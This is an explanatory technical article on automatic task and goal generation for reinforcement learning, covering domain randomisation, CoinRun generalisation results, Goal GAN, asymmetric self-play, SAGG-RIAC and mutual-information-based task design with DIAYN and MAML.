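# Generating training tasks and environments for reinforcement learning: Goal GAN, POET, automatic task design and their limits

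## Why agents trained on few tasks fail on new ones

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It has produced programs that beat world-class players at chess and Go, but this success tends to be narrow. An agent that has mastered ten levels of a video game often fails at the eleventh. One remedy is to use a program called a task generator to produce far more training tasks than a person could design one by one. Researchers have built task generators using neural networks, evolutionary search and, more recently, language models. Most are limited because they either need control over the environment's settings or produce only tasks like those the agent already meets in training.

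### A walker and its course

BipedalWalker is a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross a course from left to right. A simple course is flat ground with gaps to step across and stumps to climb over, so two numbers can describe it, the width of the gaps and the height of the stumps.

The state of the simulation at any instant consists of the position and speed of each part of the body and the shape of the ground. The agent usually receives only part of this. In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019), it receives 24 numbers at each step: ten distance readings, the angle and speed of the hull, the angles and speeds of the hips and knees, and a signal for each leg that touches the ground. The agent responds with an action, here four numbers that set the torque of the four motors. The simulation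 then computes the next state and a single number, the reward. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses some for using torque and for swinging its head. If the head hits an obstacle, the walker loses 100 and the attempt, called an episode, ends. An episode lasts at most 2,000 steps.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Researchers often give later rewards less weight, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In current work it is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the expected return.

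A task is an environment together with a reward or a goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a task as a complete specification of states, actions, starting conditions, rewards and the rule that leads from one state to the next. By this definition, a course with slightly taller stumps is a different task. Environment parameters are the numbers that fix one version of the environment, such as gap width, stump height or ground friction. Fixing all of them gives one concrete course, or level.

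The training distribution is the set of tasks an agent can meet in training, with their probabilities. A held-out task is one kept back for testing, and it matters greatly whether it comes from the same distribution. Suppose a walker trains on stumps between 0 and 3 units high. A new course with stumps 2.4 units high comes from the same distribution, but a course with stumps 4 units high, or with ice on the ground, comes from a different one. Tasks from a different distribution are common outside the laboratory. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, point to robots whose physical properties differ from the simulated ones, and to self-driving cars that meet drivers who behave in unfamiliar ways.

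### How many levels are enough

A policy that does well on its training levels and badly on new ones has overfitted. It has learned responses specific to those levels, such as lifting the left leg after forty steps because the first stump is always there. For a long time, researchers could not detect this with the standard benchmarks because they trained and tested on the same environments.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple platform game they designed. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates the levels from random seeds, so the supply is practically endless. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, from which it saw about two million.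 Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers then tested the agents on new levels from the same distribution, with no further learning. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions, for a small image-processing network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
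| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, the small network solved nearly all of them and two thirds of new levels. The gap between training and new levels was still visible with 16,000 training levels. The deeper network needed far fewer levels, but it had no advantage when trained on 100. In a second experiment, on randomly generated mazes, the gap closed only at around 128,000 training levels.

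In a harder variant of the game, with many coins spread over platforms, agents scored higher on the training levels as the set grew, from 10.4 points with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. This result was less expected, because a larger training set is usually harder to fit in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that a large set contains enough easy levels to teach skills that the hard ones require, though they did not test this explanation separately. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced a later benchmark, also found diverse environments essential for both training and evaluating agents.

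The problem persists in large pretrained models. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a model that turns camera images and a written command into movements of a robot arm. They used reinforcement learning to train it further to pick up one object and place it on another, in simulated scenes that a generative model had built. After training on a single scene, the arm succeeded in 94.3% of attempts in that scene and 53.2% in fifty others. After training on fifty scenes, it succeeded in 80.5% of attempts in those scenes and 77.9% in fifty others. The drop from 94.3% to 80.5% is partly because the training budget was fixed, so more scenes meant less practice in each.

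The same generator produced the training scenes and the fifty unseen scenes, as in CoinRun's test, although Choi and colleagues call the unseen scenes out of distribution. They also tested on scenes from other sources. The best success rates were 62.7% with scanned household objects and 63.3% with objects from a different generative model, about 20 points below the rates on the training scenes. On three hand-designed tabletop scenes, success rose from 36.1% after training on one generated scene to 74.3% after training on a hundred, less than 5 points below the rate on the training scenes. Training on more scenes therefore also helped outside the generator's distribution, but the size of the remaining gap depended on where the test scenes came from.

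### What can vary, and what counts as success

A generator can change several parts of a task. The smallest change is a new goal, such as having the walker stop at the tenth stump instead of the third. This requires a goal-conditioned policy, which receives the goal as an additional input and acts to reach it. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description together with a function that measures progress towards what the description specifies, and on their account tasks with different goals differ only in their rewards. A generator can also change the reward without telling the agent, for example by doubling the penalty on torque, so that the agent has to learn from experience that a gait using less torque now earns a higher reward.

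Changes to the terrain or the dynamics go further because they alter what happens when the agent acts. With wider gaps, taller stumps or lower friction, a gait that worked before may end in a fall. Finally, a generator can replace the whole environment, with new objects and rules that no setting of gap width and stump height could express. Each of these larger changes requires a generator that can modify more of the environment. A goal generator can leave the simulator as it is, but a terrain generator must be able to change the ground.

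Success on a new task can mean acting well at once or learning quickly. Cobbe and colleagues measured the first, known as zero-shot performance. An earlier benchmark based on the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* measured something closer to the second, since it allowed agents a million steps of further training on the test levels. Meta-reinforcement learning aims to train agents to adapt much faster, within a few episodes. In an inner loop, the agent spends a few episodes on one task and changes its behaviour, either by updating its network or by carrying information forward in memory. An outer loop repeats this over many tasks and adjusts the agent to maximise its return after adaptation. If the walker's sensors cannot register friction, for example, a zero-shot policy needs one gait that is tolerable on every surface, while an adaptive agent can slip in the first episode and shorten its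 steps in the second. Both kinds of agent depend on the supply of training tasks, because an agent that has practised adapting only to friction cannot be expected to adapt well to a weak motor.

### Random courses

The simplest task generator, domain randomisation, builds a new level for every episode by drawing the environment parameters at random from a fixed range. Roboticists adopted it to transfer policies from simulation to real machines, and they vary textures, masses, friction and sensor noise widely. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) explains that this variation makes real conditions less likely to fall outside what the agent has practised. It applies the same idea to language-model agents that use software tools, with garbled text in place of sensor noise and temporary tool errors in place of faulty motors.

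Domain randomisation ignores how well the agent is doing, which wastes much of the walker's training. As an invented example, suppose gap width and stump height are each drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, the walker is physically able to handle up to 4 of either, and its present policy copes with up to 3. If the two obstacles do not affect each other, the walker could learn to cross 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of random courses, and it already crosses 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. That leaves 84% of courses impossible, 9% trivial and 7% from which the walker can learn something new.

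The walker can handle a smaller share of courses when the terrain has more parameters. If it can handle a fraction f of the range of each of d independent parameters, it can handle fᵈ of the courses. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of the walker with eight terrain parameters, including stump height and pit width. If the walker could handle half of each range, it could handle one course in 256. Real obstacles interact, so the formula is only a rough guide. A designer can narrow the ranges, but needs to know the walker's limits to do it well, and a range that suits a beginner soon becomes trivial.

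Portelas and colleagues ran the experiment with stumps of average height 0 to 3 and a spacing of 0 to 6 between them. They counted a course as mastered when the return exceeded 230, a threshold taken from the experiments with POET, a system that evolves courses together with the walkers that cross them. After 20 million steps on random courses, the standard walker had mastered 18% of a test set spread evenly over the same ranges. A walker with legs half as long mastered no courses in 31 of 32 runs, while a larger four-legged walker mastered nearly the whole test set. The courses were the same for all three, so the difficulty of a fixed range depends on the body that has to cross it.

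The test set behind the 18% included courses that no policy could cross. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023), which used the same ranges, notes that the walker's leg length makes some of them impossible. But random training also left feasible courses unlearned, since the share rose to about 40% on the same test set when Portelas and colleagues let a program choose the courses according to the walker's progress.

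In *TeachMyAgent*, a benchmark for programs that select training tasks, Romac, Portelas and colleagues (2021) deliberately made many tasks impossible in one test and trivial in another. They treat stumps higher than 3 as impossible for the standard walker. Extending the range of stump heights to 9 made almost 80% of courses unfeasible. Extending it down to −3, with every negative height set to zero, made half of the range trivial.

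CoinRun also drew its levels at random, but there it worked well because Cobbe and colleagues designed the game so that existing algorithms, given enough levels and time, learn to solve nearly all of them. Human designers had therefore removed the impossible levels before training.

### Three demands on a generator

Training tasks must first be solvable. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of solvability in a grid world where the agent receives an instruction, such as to go to a ball and then to a red square, and a reward of 1 only for completing it. When the program drew instructions and grids independently, 2.7% of the combinations were solvable; for example, an instruction might mention a red door in a grid without doors. Agents trained on these random combinations solved almost nothing in the tests. Restricting each instruction to objects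 present in the grid raised the solvable share to 83.4%. Agents trained on random combinations of this kind solved about 92% of a hand-designed test set, as did agents trained with two methods that selected tasks adaptively.

Second, a task must be informative for the current agent. Learning algorithms compare attempts and strengthen the actions that led to better returns than expected, so the agent learns little if every attempt fails in the same way or every attempt succeeds. The walker has less of this problem because it is rewarded for all forward movement, but a course full of unclimbable stumps still stops it at the first one. Different tasks become informative as the agent learns, which is the reason to use a curriculum, a choice of training tasks that changes with the agent. The program that reached 40% used one. For each new course, it found the most similar earlier one and computed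 the absolute difference between the two returns, |r_new − r_old|. It then drew more courses from regions where the difference was large, whether the walker was improving there or getting worse.

The separate evidence for this requirement is weaker than the evidence for the first. A program that selects tasks for progress also avoids impossible courses, so the gain from 18% to 40% combines the two effects. In the two settings where nearly every task was solvable, the four-legged walker and the restricted grid world, random tasks eventually worked as well as selected ones.

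The third requirement is variety. CoinRun and the robot arm show what happens when a whole training set lacks it, but a curriculum can also lose variety during training. Portelas and colleagues used their knowledge of the courses to write a curriculum by hand. It drew courses from a small window of parameters, starting with low, widely spaced stumps, and moved the window towards harder courses whenever the average return over the last fifty courses passed 230. The standard walker learned faster with this curriculum than with any other for the first 10 million steps, and then its performance fell. The window had reached courses the walker could not master and stayed there, while the walker lost the ability to complete easier ones. With the four-legged walker, the handmade curriculum finished behind every alternative, including random courses.

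The easiest way to make courses more varied is to widen the range they are drawn from, but most of the courses this adds may be impossible. When Portelas and colleagues raised the maximum average stump height from 3 to 5 and kept the test set the same, the standard walker's result under random training fell from 18% to 13%. Under the program that followed its progress, the result fell from 40% to 34%, a drop small enough to be chance.

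## Goal GAN: generating goals of intermediate difficulty

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) introduced Goal GAN, a task generator that changes only the goal. It generates goals that the agent reaches on some attempts but not others, and it learns which goals these are from the results of the agent's latest attempts.

The main robot used to test Goal GAN is the "ant", a simulated body with four legs and eight motors. A goal is a point on the floor, and the ant has 500 steps to bring its centre of mass within half a metre of that point.

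### Sparse rewards and coverage

The ant receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. Researchers call such a reward sparse. A state s counts as reaching the goal g if d(f(s), g) ≤ ε, where f reduces the 41 numbers that describe the ant's state to its two floor coordinates, d is the distance between two points, and ε is the tolerance of half a metre.

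Because the episode ends at the first reward, the return is either 0 or 1. The expected return of a policy π on a goal g, written Rᵍ(π), is therefore the probability that the policy reaches g in time. Florensa and colleagues train a single goal-conditioned policy to maximise coverage, which is the average of this probability over all the test goals:

coverage(π) = E[Rᵍ(π)], with g drawn uniformly from the test goals.

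An ant has a coverage of 0.5 if it always reaches the points in one half of a maze and never those in the other half, or if it reaches each point on half of its attempts at it.

A sparse reward is easy to specify because a program only has to detect whether the ant has reached the goal. Straight-line distance is a poor measure of progress in a maze, where the right route may first lead away from the goal. But with a sparse reward, an agent that never reaches a goal always receives 0, so it can't learn from its attempts.

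### Which goals to practise

Florensa and colleagues restrict training to goals of intermediate difficulty, which they define as the set

{g : 0.1 ≤ Rᵍ(π) ≤ 0.9}.

On goals outside these limits, the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so it learns little. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, groups Goal GAN with methods that use intermediate difficulty as an approximation to learning progress. Learnability, a score other researchers used later, has no sharp limits and peaks at a success rate of one half.

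The program estimates Rᵍ(π) from the agent's most recent training attempts and gives each goal a label y. Suppose the ant has tried three goals five times each. It never reached the first, so the success rate is 0 and the label is 0. It reached the second twice, so the rate is 0.4 and the label is 1. It reached the third all five times, so the rate is 1, but the label is 0 because a goal that is too easy gets the same label as one that is too hard.

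The exact limits hardly matter because most goals get at most four attempts. Among these, a goal with mixed results has a success rate between 0.25 and 0.75, so any lower limit between 0 and 0.25 and any upper limit between 0.75 and 1 would give the same labels. In practice, the rule keeps a goal if the agent has reached it at least once and failed at least once. The attempts come from a slightly older version of the policy, but the agent learned only slightly faster when Florensa and colleagues ran three new attempts at each goal instead.

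### How the generator learns

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. In Goal GAN, the generator G turns four random numbers, z, into a goal. The discriminator D gives any goal a score, which should be high for goals of intermediate difficulty. The two networks compete with each other, and the generator is not rewarded for defeating the agent.

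Florensa and colleagues modified a version known as the least-squares GAN. Training adjusts the discriminator to minimise

E[y(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)²] + E[(D(G(z)) + 1)²],

where the first average runs over the goals the agent has just attempted and the second over newly generated goals. The first term pushes the score of goals labelled 1 towards 1. The middle term pushes the score of goals labelled 0 towards −1, and the last does the same for the generator's output. If the discriminator currently gives all three of the ant's goals a score of 0.5, the goal it reached twice adds (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 to the loss. The other two add (0.5 + 1)² = 2.25 each, so they produce the larger corrections.

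Training adjusts the generator to minimise E[D(G(z))²], which moves its goals towards places where the discriminator's score is 0. The target is 0 because of how the discriminator scores goals when it is optimal. At a point where accepted goals have density p, rejected goals n and generated goals q, the score that minimises the discriminator's loss is (p − n − q)/(p + n + q). This equals 0 where generated goals are as dense as accepted ones and there are no rejected ones. The score is lower where rejected goals are common, so the generator moves its goals away from those places.

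An ordinary least-squares GAN lacks the middle term and learns only from examples it should imitate. The middle term lets Goal GAN also learn from goals the agent always missed or always reached, which helps because goals labeled 1 can be scarce.

### A round of training

Each round starts with a batch of goals, two thirds from the generator and one third from a store of earlier goals (200 and 100 in the published plots). The agent practises reaching them with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the program labels them from the results, and the two networks train on the labels for 200 steps.

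The old goals are included to stop the policy from forgetting, the problem that spoiled the handmade curriculum for the walker. To avoid near-duplicates, the program adds a goal to the store only if it is further than ε from every goal already there.

In the first round, an untrained ant can reach almost none of the goals that an untrained generator proposes, so nearly every label would be 0. Florensa and colleagues therefore run the untrained policy first and train the generator to imitate the positions the ant visits, since the ant has some chance of reaching those again.

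The method makes three assumptions about the goal space. First, a policy trained on enough goals in an area should also reach the goals between them. Second, that policy should occasionally reach goals just outside the area, which provides the next goals of intermediate difficulty. Third, if a goal is reachable at all, some policy should reach it reliably, since otherwise the agent could practise a goal forever without mastering it.

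### Results with the ant and the point mass

The ant has to reach any point in an open square ten metres wide in the free-ant experiment, and any point in a U-shaped maze in the maze experiment. In both settings, coverage, averaged over ten runs, rose faster with Goal GAN than with any of four alternatives.

Two of the alternatives had no curriculum. Drawing goals uniformly did very poorly because the ant spent too many attempts on goals it could not reach. Adding a penalty proportional to the distance from the goal did not solve the problem, since the ant ended up standing still to avoid larger penalties. The other two alternatives, asymmetric self-play and SAGG-RIAC, were curricula from earlier work.

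To test whether the labels mattered, Florensa and colleagues trained the GAN on every goal from the previous round, whatever its label. The goals still spread outwards, because the program adds random noise to each generated goal, but the spread no longer depended on the ant's progress, and the ant learned more slowly. They also built an oracle that drew reachable goals at random, tested the policy on each and kept only those of intermediate difficulty. The oracle needs orders of magnitude more attempts, so it serves only as an upper bound on performance, which Goal GAN came close to matching.

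Goal GAN achieved this even though only about 20% of its goals were of intermediate difficulty. That figure comes from plots that include stored goals, many of which the ant had already mastered, so the share among new goals may have been higher. The share stayed around 20% as the policy improved, which means the generator kept adjusting its goals to the ant's ability. A curriculum can apparently be useful even if most of its goals are too easy or too hard, as long as each round includes some informative ones.

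Florensa and colleagues also tried choosing goals by learning progress instead of success rate, and the ant learned about equally well. The program that followed the walker's progress used the same principle. Measuring progress took more attempts, because it requires testing the policy on the same goal before and after an update.

In a third environment, the agent moves a point through a maze with several branching paths. Goals of intermediate difficulty lie at the end of each explored path, so they form separate clusters. The generator followed all of these clusters without being given their number. In the run that Florensa and colleagues show, coverage was 0.014 at the first round, 0.53 at the tenth, 0.78 at the thirtieth and 0.98 at the hundredth.

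In the last environment, most of the goal space is unreachable because a point can move only within a narrow strip of an N-dimensional cube. The strip fills 20% of the space in two dimensions and 1.2% in three, and each further dimension multiplies the share by 0.06. Over five runs for each setting, uniform sampling and the GAN without labels performed much worse as N grew, while Goal GAN declined much less. The distance penalty that had failed with the ant achieved perfect coverage here, because the best policy is to move in a straight line.

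### Asymmetric self-play

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin et al., 2017) uses a second policy to generate tasks, an approach since reused with language models. The two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same body. Alice moves until it chooses to stop. Bob must then return to where Alice started or, if the environment can be reset, start from the same place and reach the state where Alice stopped. The goals need no separate description, but the environment must be reversible or resettable.

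If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, Bob's reward is proportional to −t_B and Alice's to max(0, t_B − t_A). When Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps that remained in the episode when Alice stopped. With a limit of 200 steps, Alice gets 190 − 10 = 180 if she stops after 10 steps at a goal Bob cannot reach, but only 150 − 50 = 100 if she stops after 50. If Bob succeeds in 8 steps where Alice took 10, Alice gets nothing. Alice therefore does best by choosing the nearest goal that Bob cannot yet reach.

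Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in environments with finitely many states and predictable transitions, Bob knows the fastest route between any two states if neither policy can improve against the other. In a grid world with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice's tasks involved one object at first, then two, then three. Bob later learned to reach a flag there much faster than an agent trained on that task alone.

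With the ant, self-play learned more slowly than Goal GAN. Florensa and colleagues point out that their plots understate the difference because they leave out Alice's training episodes, and Alice needs as many as Bob. Florensa, Held and other colleagues had examined the method's failures in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where Alice proposed starting points instead of goals. In a point-mass maze, Bob never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of the starting points.

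They identified two causes. First, Alice chose continuous actions from a bell curve, whose single peak meant that it tended to settle on moving in one direction. Second, if Bob improved faster than Alice, Bob became quicker on every task Alice could propose. Alice's reward was then 0 everywhere, so it had no signal for finding harder tasks. To illustrate this, the researchers programmed an artificial Bob and suddenly enlarged the area it could handle, after which Alice remained stuck.

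Sukhbaatar and colleagues object that such a sudden jump is unlikely in practice. They concede the other point, reporting that Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction when they trained a simulated swimming worm. They suggest using several Alices that have to behave differently. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) adds the more general limit that Alice can propose only goals it has learned to reach.

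### SAGG-RIAC

*Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) presents SAGG-RIAC, a method for robots that must learn many movements from limited practice. The method divides the goal space into regions and records how close the robot comes to each goal it attempts. In the simplest version, competence is minus the squared distance between the goal and the point reached, or 0 if the robot is close enough.

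A region is interesting if competence there is changing. The program takes the latest ζ attempts in the region, sums the competence over the older half and over the newer half, and divides the absolute difference by ζ. If ζ is 4 and the latest competences are −4, −4, −1 and −1, the sums are −8 and −2, and the interest is 6/4 = 1.5. Interest is 0 in a region the robot has mastered and in one where it always fails by the same margin. Falling competence also raises interest, so the robot returns to skills it is losing.

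When a region has accumulated enough attempts, the program splits it in two to separate areas of high interest from areas of low interest. It typically draws 70% of goals from regions chosen in proportion to their interest and 20% from the whole space. It picks the remaining 10% close to the goal with the lowest competence in an interesting region.

Florensa and colleagues report that the growing number of regions slowed SAGG-RIAC down in the ant experiments. SAGG-RIAC sampled more goals in areas that already had many regions and then divided those areas further, which left fewer goals for areas the ant had not explored.

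Florensa and colleagues had adapted both competing methods themselves. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had designed self-play to speed up learning on a single target task and had tested it with discrete actions, which let Alice keep trying several directions. For SAGG-RIAC, Florensa and colleagues replaced the component that learns movements with their own algorithm, used the recommended settings where these existed and searched for the rest. The results are good evidence that Goal GAN suits the problem it was built for, but weaker evidence about the other two methods in general.

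### Later methods

The GAN itself may not be essential. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019) kept the rule about intermediate difficulty but generated goals more simply. Whenever the ant reached its goal, they let it continue with random actions for a fixed number of steps and used some of the states it visited as new goals, so the new goals were always reachable. This performed about as well as Goal GAN in both ant environments, though it required extra simulator steps.

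*Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2023) replaced the GAN with a network that predicts the agent's chance of success on any goal. A second model estimates whether a goal is valid, based on the states the agent has reached. The curriculum is a set of 100 candidate goals that move towards valid areas of medium predicted difficulty while repelling one another. When the agent has mastered every goal, only the repulsion and the validity model still affect the candidates, so they spread out over the whole space and reveal anything the agent has forgotten.

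Over four runs per environment, this method achieved higher coverage than Goal GAN in four point mazes and in two robot-arm tasks with added obstacles. It performed about as well as its competitors on an ant maze and a pick-and-place task. When Castanet and colleagues added walls midway through training, the method regained its earlier coverage and Goal GAN did not. Goal GAN was the weakest of the established methods they tested, which they attribute to unstable GAN training and unreachable goals. They trained every method with a different learning algorithm from the one Florensa and colleagues had used, so this time Goal GAN was the method that had been adapted for the comparison.

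Prakash, Mohsenin and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Goal Generation Using Dynamical Distance Learning*, chose goals by their distance from the start instead of by how often the agent reaches them. They trained a network to predict how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another, then picked goals from the furthest states it had visited. As the agent improves, it travels further and the goals become harder. On three robot-arm tasks and one ant task, with four runs each, agents learned faster than with random goals but mostly ended at the same level. The paper does not compare the method with Goal GAN. The method may also choose a distant state that the agent reached once by luck but cannot reach reliably, a problem that measuring the success rate would reveal.

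Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) pose a more basic challenge in *A Single Goal is All You Need*. They gave an agent the same very hard goal in every training episode, such as putting a peg into a hole. Random actions never achieved any of their three robot-arm goals in 600,000 episodes, so by the reasoning behind Goal GAN the agent should have learned nothing. Yet it first put a lid on a box after about 3,200 attempts and first inserted the peg after about 15,900. On all four tasks it did considerably better than an agent given a human-designed range of easy, medium and hard goals.

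The learning algorithm is probably part of the explanation. It learns from every episode which states tend to follow which actions, even when the agent doesn't reach its goal. Liu and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the method works so well. Their agent also had to master only one goal, while Goal GAN aims for all of them, and the range of goals used for comparison did not adapt to the agent. Still, the result shows that the need for goals of intermediate difficulty depends on how the agent learns.

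### How far the goals can reach

Goal GAN does not change the environment parameters, so half of the usual objection to task generators does not apply to it. The narrow-strip experiment also shows that the designer does not need to know which goals are reachable.

The designer still has to choose the goal space, the distance measure and the tolerance. For the ant, a goal is a position on the floor, so the agent never practises standing on two legs or turning around on the spot. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues showed that a learned distance could replace the hand-chosen one with comparable coverage, but extending the goal space was harder. When a goal for the point mass included velocity as well as position, learning slowed. For the ant, they had to restrict the goals to stable poses. Castanet and colleagues tested only goal spaces with few dimensions, and Liu and colleagues consider it still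 difficult to scale such methods beyond two-dimensional navigation.

Goal GAN trains the ant in one maze and tests it on goals in that same maze. High coverage shows that the ant can reach points it may never have practised reaching, but not that it could cross a maze with a different layout.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) extends the idea from a single fixed world to many grid worlds with different objects and rules. Its method, ULEE, trains an agent on self-generated goals that the agent is not told and has to discover over several episodes. ULEE keeps the limits of 0.1 and 0.9 but applies them to the success rate after the agent has had time to adapt. A separate policy searches each world for difficult goals, and a network predicts how difficult they are.

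Pappalardo tested the agent on held-out tasks from the same distribution of worlds. Within 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many goals as a random agent or one pre-trained with an established method that uses no such curriculum, but on two of the three benchmarks it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks. On a set of fourteen tasks with different layouts, it earned some reward on every task, though the average return ranged from 0.01 to 0.75.

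The choice of goal space still mattered. On a task that requires unlocking a door, the agent averaged 0.75 when Pappalardo defined a goal by the number of objects of each kind in the grid, but 0.02 when he defined it by the agent's position and the exact arrangement of the grid. The worlds in which the agent practised came from an existing benchmark, not from ULEE, and the benchmark's designers had written the program that combines the objects and rules.

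## Designing tasks by mutual information

Before Goal GAN can start, a designer must decide which part of the state counts as a goal. Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid that decision. They let an agent explore an environment with no reward, turned the behaviours it developed into reward functions, and used these as practice tasks for meta-reinforcement learning. People normally write such tasks by hand, which is tedious, and the agent adapts best to new tasks that resemble the ones it practised. The method generates only rewards, so it does not need control of the environment parameters.

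### What mutual information measures

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Here the quantities are a code z, drawn at random at the start of each episode, and a state s that the agent visits during the episode:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

H(Z), the entropy of the code, is the uncertainty about the code before observing a state, and H(Z | S) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose an ant receives code 1 or code 2 with equal probability, so H(Z) is one bit. If the ant stays in the left half of a room on code 1 and in the right half on code 2, its position identifies the code, and the mutual information is one bit. If it wanders in the same way on both codes, its position gives no information about the code, and the mutual information is 0.

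### From codes to reward functions

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, a method that increases this quantity by training two networks. The first is a policy that receives the code as an extra input and keeps the same code for a whole episode. The behaviour that a code produces is called a skill. The second network, the discriminator, looks at a single state and estimates the probability D(z|s) that each code produced it. Training improves these estimates, and it rewards the policy for reaching states from which the discriminator can identify the code:

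r = log D(z|s) − log p(z).

With 20 equally likely codes, p(z) is 0.05. The reward is log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.89, in a state where the discriminator gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, and 0 in a state where it does no better than chance. The policy also receives a bonus for acting randomly. This bonus pushes skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly stays recognisable only if it stays far from the states of other skills.

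The two networks have compatible objectives, which avoids many of the instabilities of adversarial methods such as asymmetric self-play. Eysenbach and colleagues also fixed the probability of sampling each code. When they ran an earlier method that learned these probabilities, it soon sampled only a handful of skills and stopped training the rest.

Without any task reward, DIAYN trained the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane, to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. The simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line.

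Gupta and colleagues keep the discriminator and discard the policy. Each code z defines a task with the reward r_z(s) = log D(z|s), which is highest in the states that were typical of that code's skill. (Dropping log p(z) changes every reward by the same constant.) The new agent does not receive the code, so it has to learn from its rewards which states earn the most.

### Learning a starting point

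The agent practises these tasks with MAML, a method that Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML searches for network weights θ from which the agent can learn a new task quickly. In the inner loop, the agent makes a few attempts at task z and takes a gradient step towards a higher expected return J_z:

θ′_z = θ + α∇J_z(θ).

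The agent then makes new attempts with the weights θ′_z. The outer loop uses these to adjust the starting weights, so that the return after the inner step increases:

θ ← θ + β∇_θ Σ_z J_z(θ′_z).

The constants α and β set the step sizes. For example, suppose half of the tasks reward an ant for walking left and half for walking right. Ordinary training on all the tasks at once might produce an ant that stands still. MAML searches for weights from which one step of learning is enough to make the ant walk in either direction. When a person later supplies a new reward, the agent starts from θ and learns by ordinary gradient steps.

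### The case for uniform exploration

Gupta and colleagues also argue that mutual information produces the best possible practice tasks when nothing is known about the test tasks. They start with a simple problem in which the dynamics are deterministic and the agent earns a reward only if it ends an episode in an unknown goal state g. The agent explores with a fixed policy until it ends an episode in g, then returns there every time. It doesn't remember which states it has tried, so it may try the same wrong state repeatedly.

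If exploration ends in g with probability ρ(g), finding g takes 1/ρ(g) episodes on average. When the goals have probabilities p(g), the expected search time is

Σ p(g)/ρ(g).

If the goal distribution p is known, the best exploration visits each goal g with probability ρ(g) proportional to the square root of p(g). Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) derive this rule in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*. The expected time to find the goal is lowest when a small increase in ρ(g) would save the same amount of time for every g. The saving per unit of added probability is p(g)/ρ(g)², so it is equal for all goals only if ρ(g) is proportional to √p(g).

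Suppose there are two goals with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The table compares three ways of dividing the exploration between them.

| Exploration | Share for common goal | Share for rare goal | Expected episodes | Expected episodes if the rare goal is always the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches p | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Square-root rule | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |

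The square-root rule does best if the assumed probabilities are right. Exploring goals in proportion to those probabilities is no better than exploring them uniformly, since with n goals both take n episodes on average.

In the unsupervised case p is unknown, so Gupta and colleagues judge exploration by its worst case. Any non-uniform policy reaches some state with a probability below 1/n, and in the worst case that state is always the goal. Uniform exploration takes n episodes whatever p is, which is the lowest possible worst case. Gupta and colleagues treat the search time as a form of regret, a quantity that other generators use to choose levels.

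One way to design tasks is to use the mutual information between the code and the final state. It is highest when each code leads to exactly one final state and the codes together cover all final states equally. Tasks built from such codes have uniformly distributed goals, so a meta-learner that practises on them should learn to explore uniformly.

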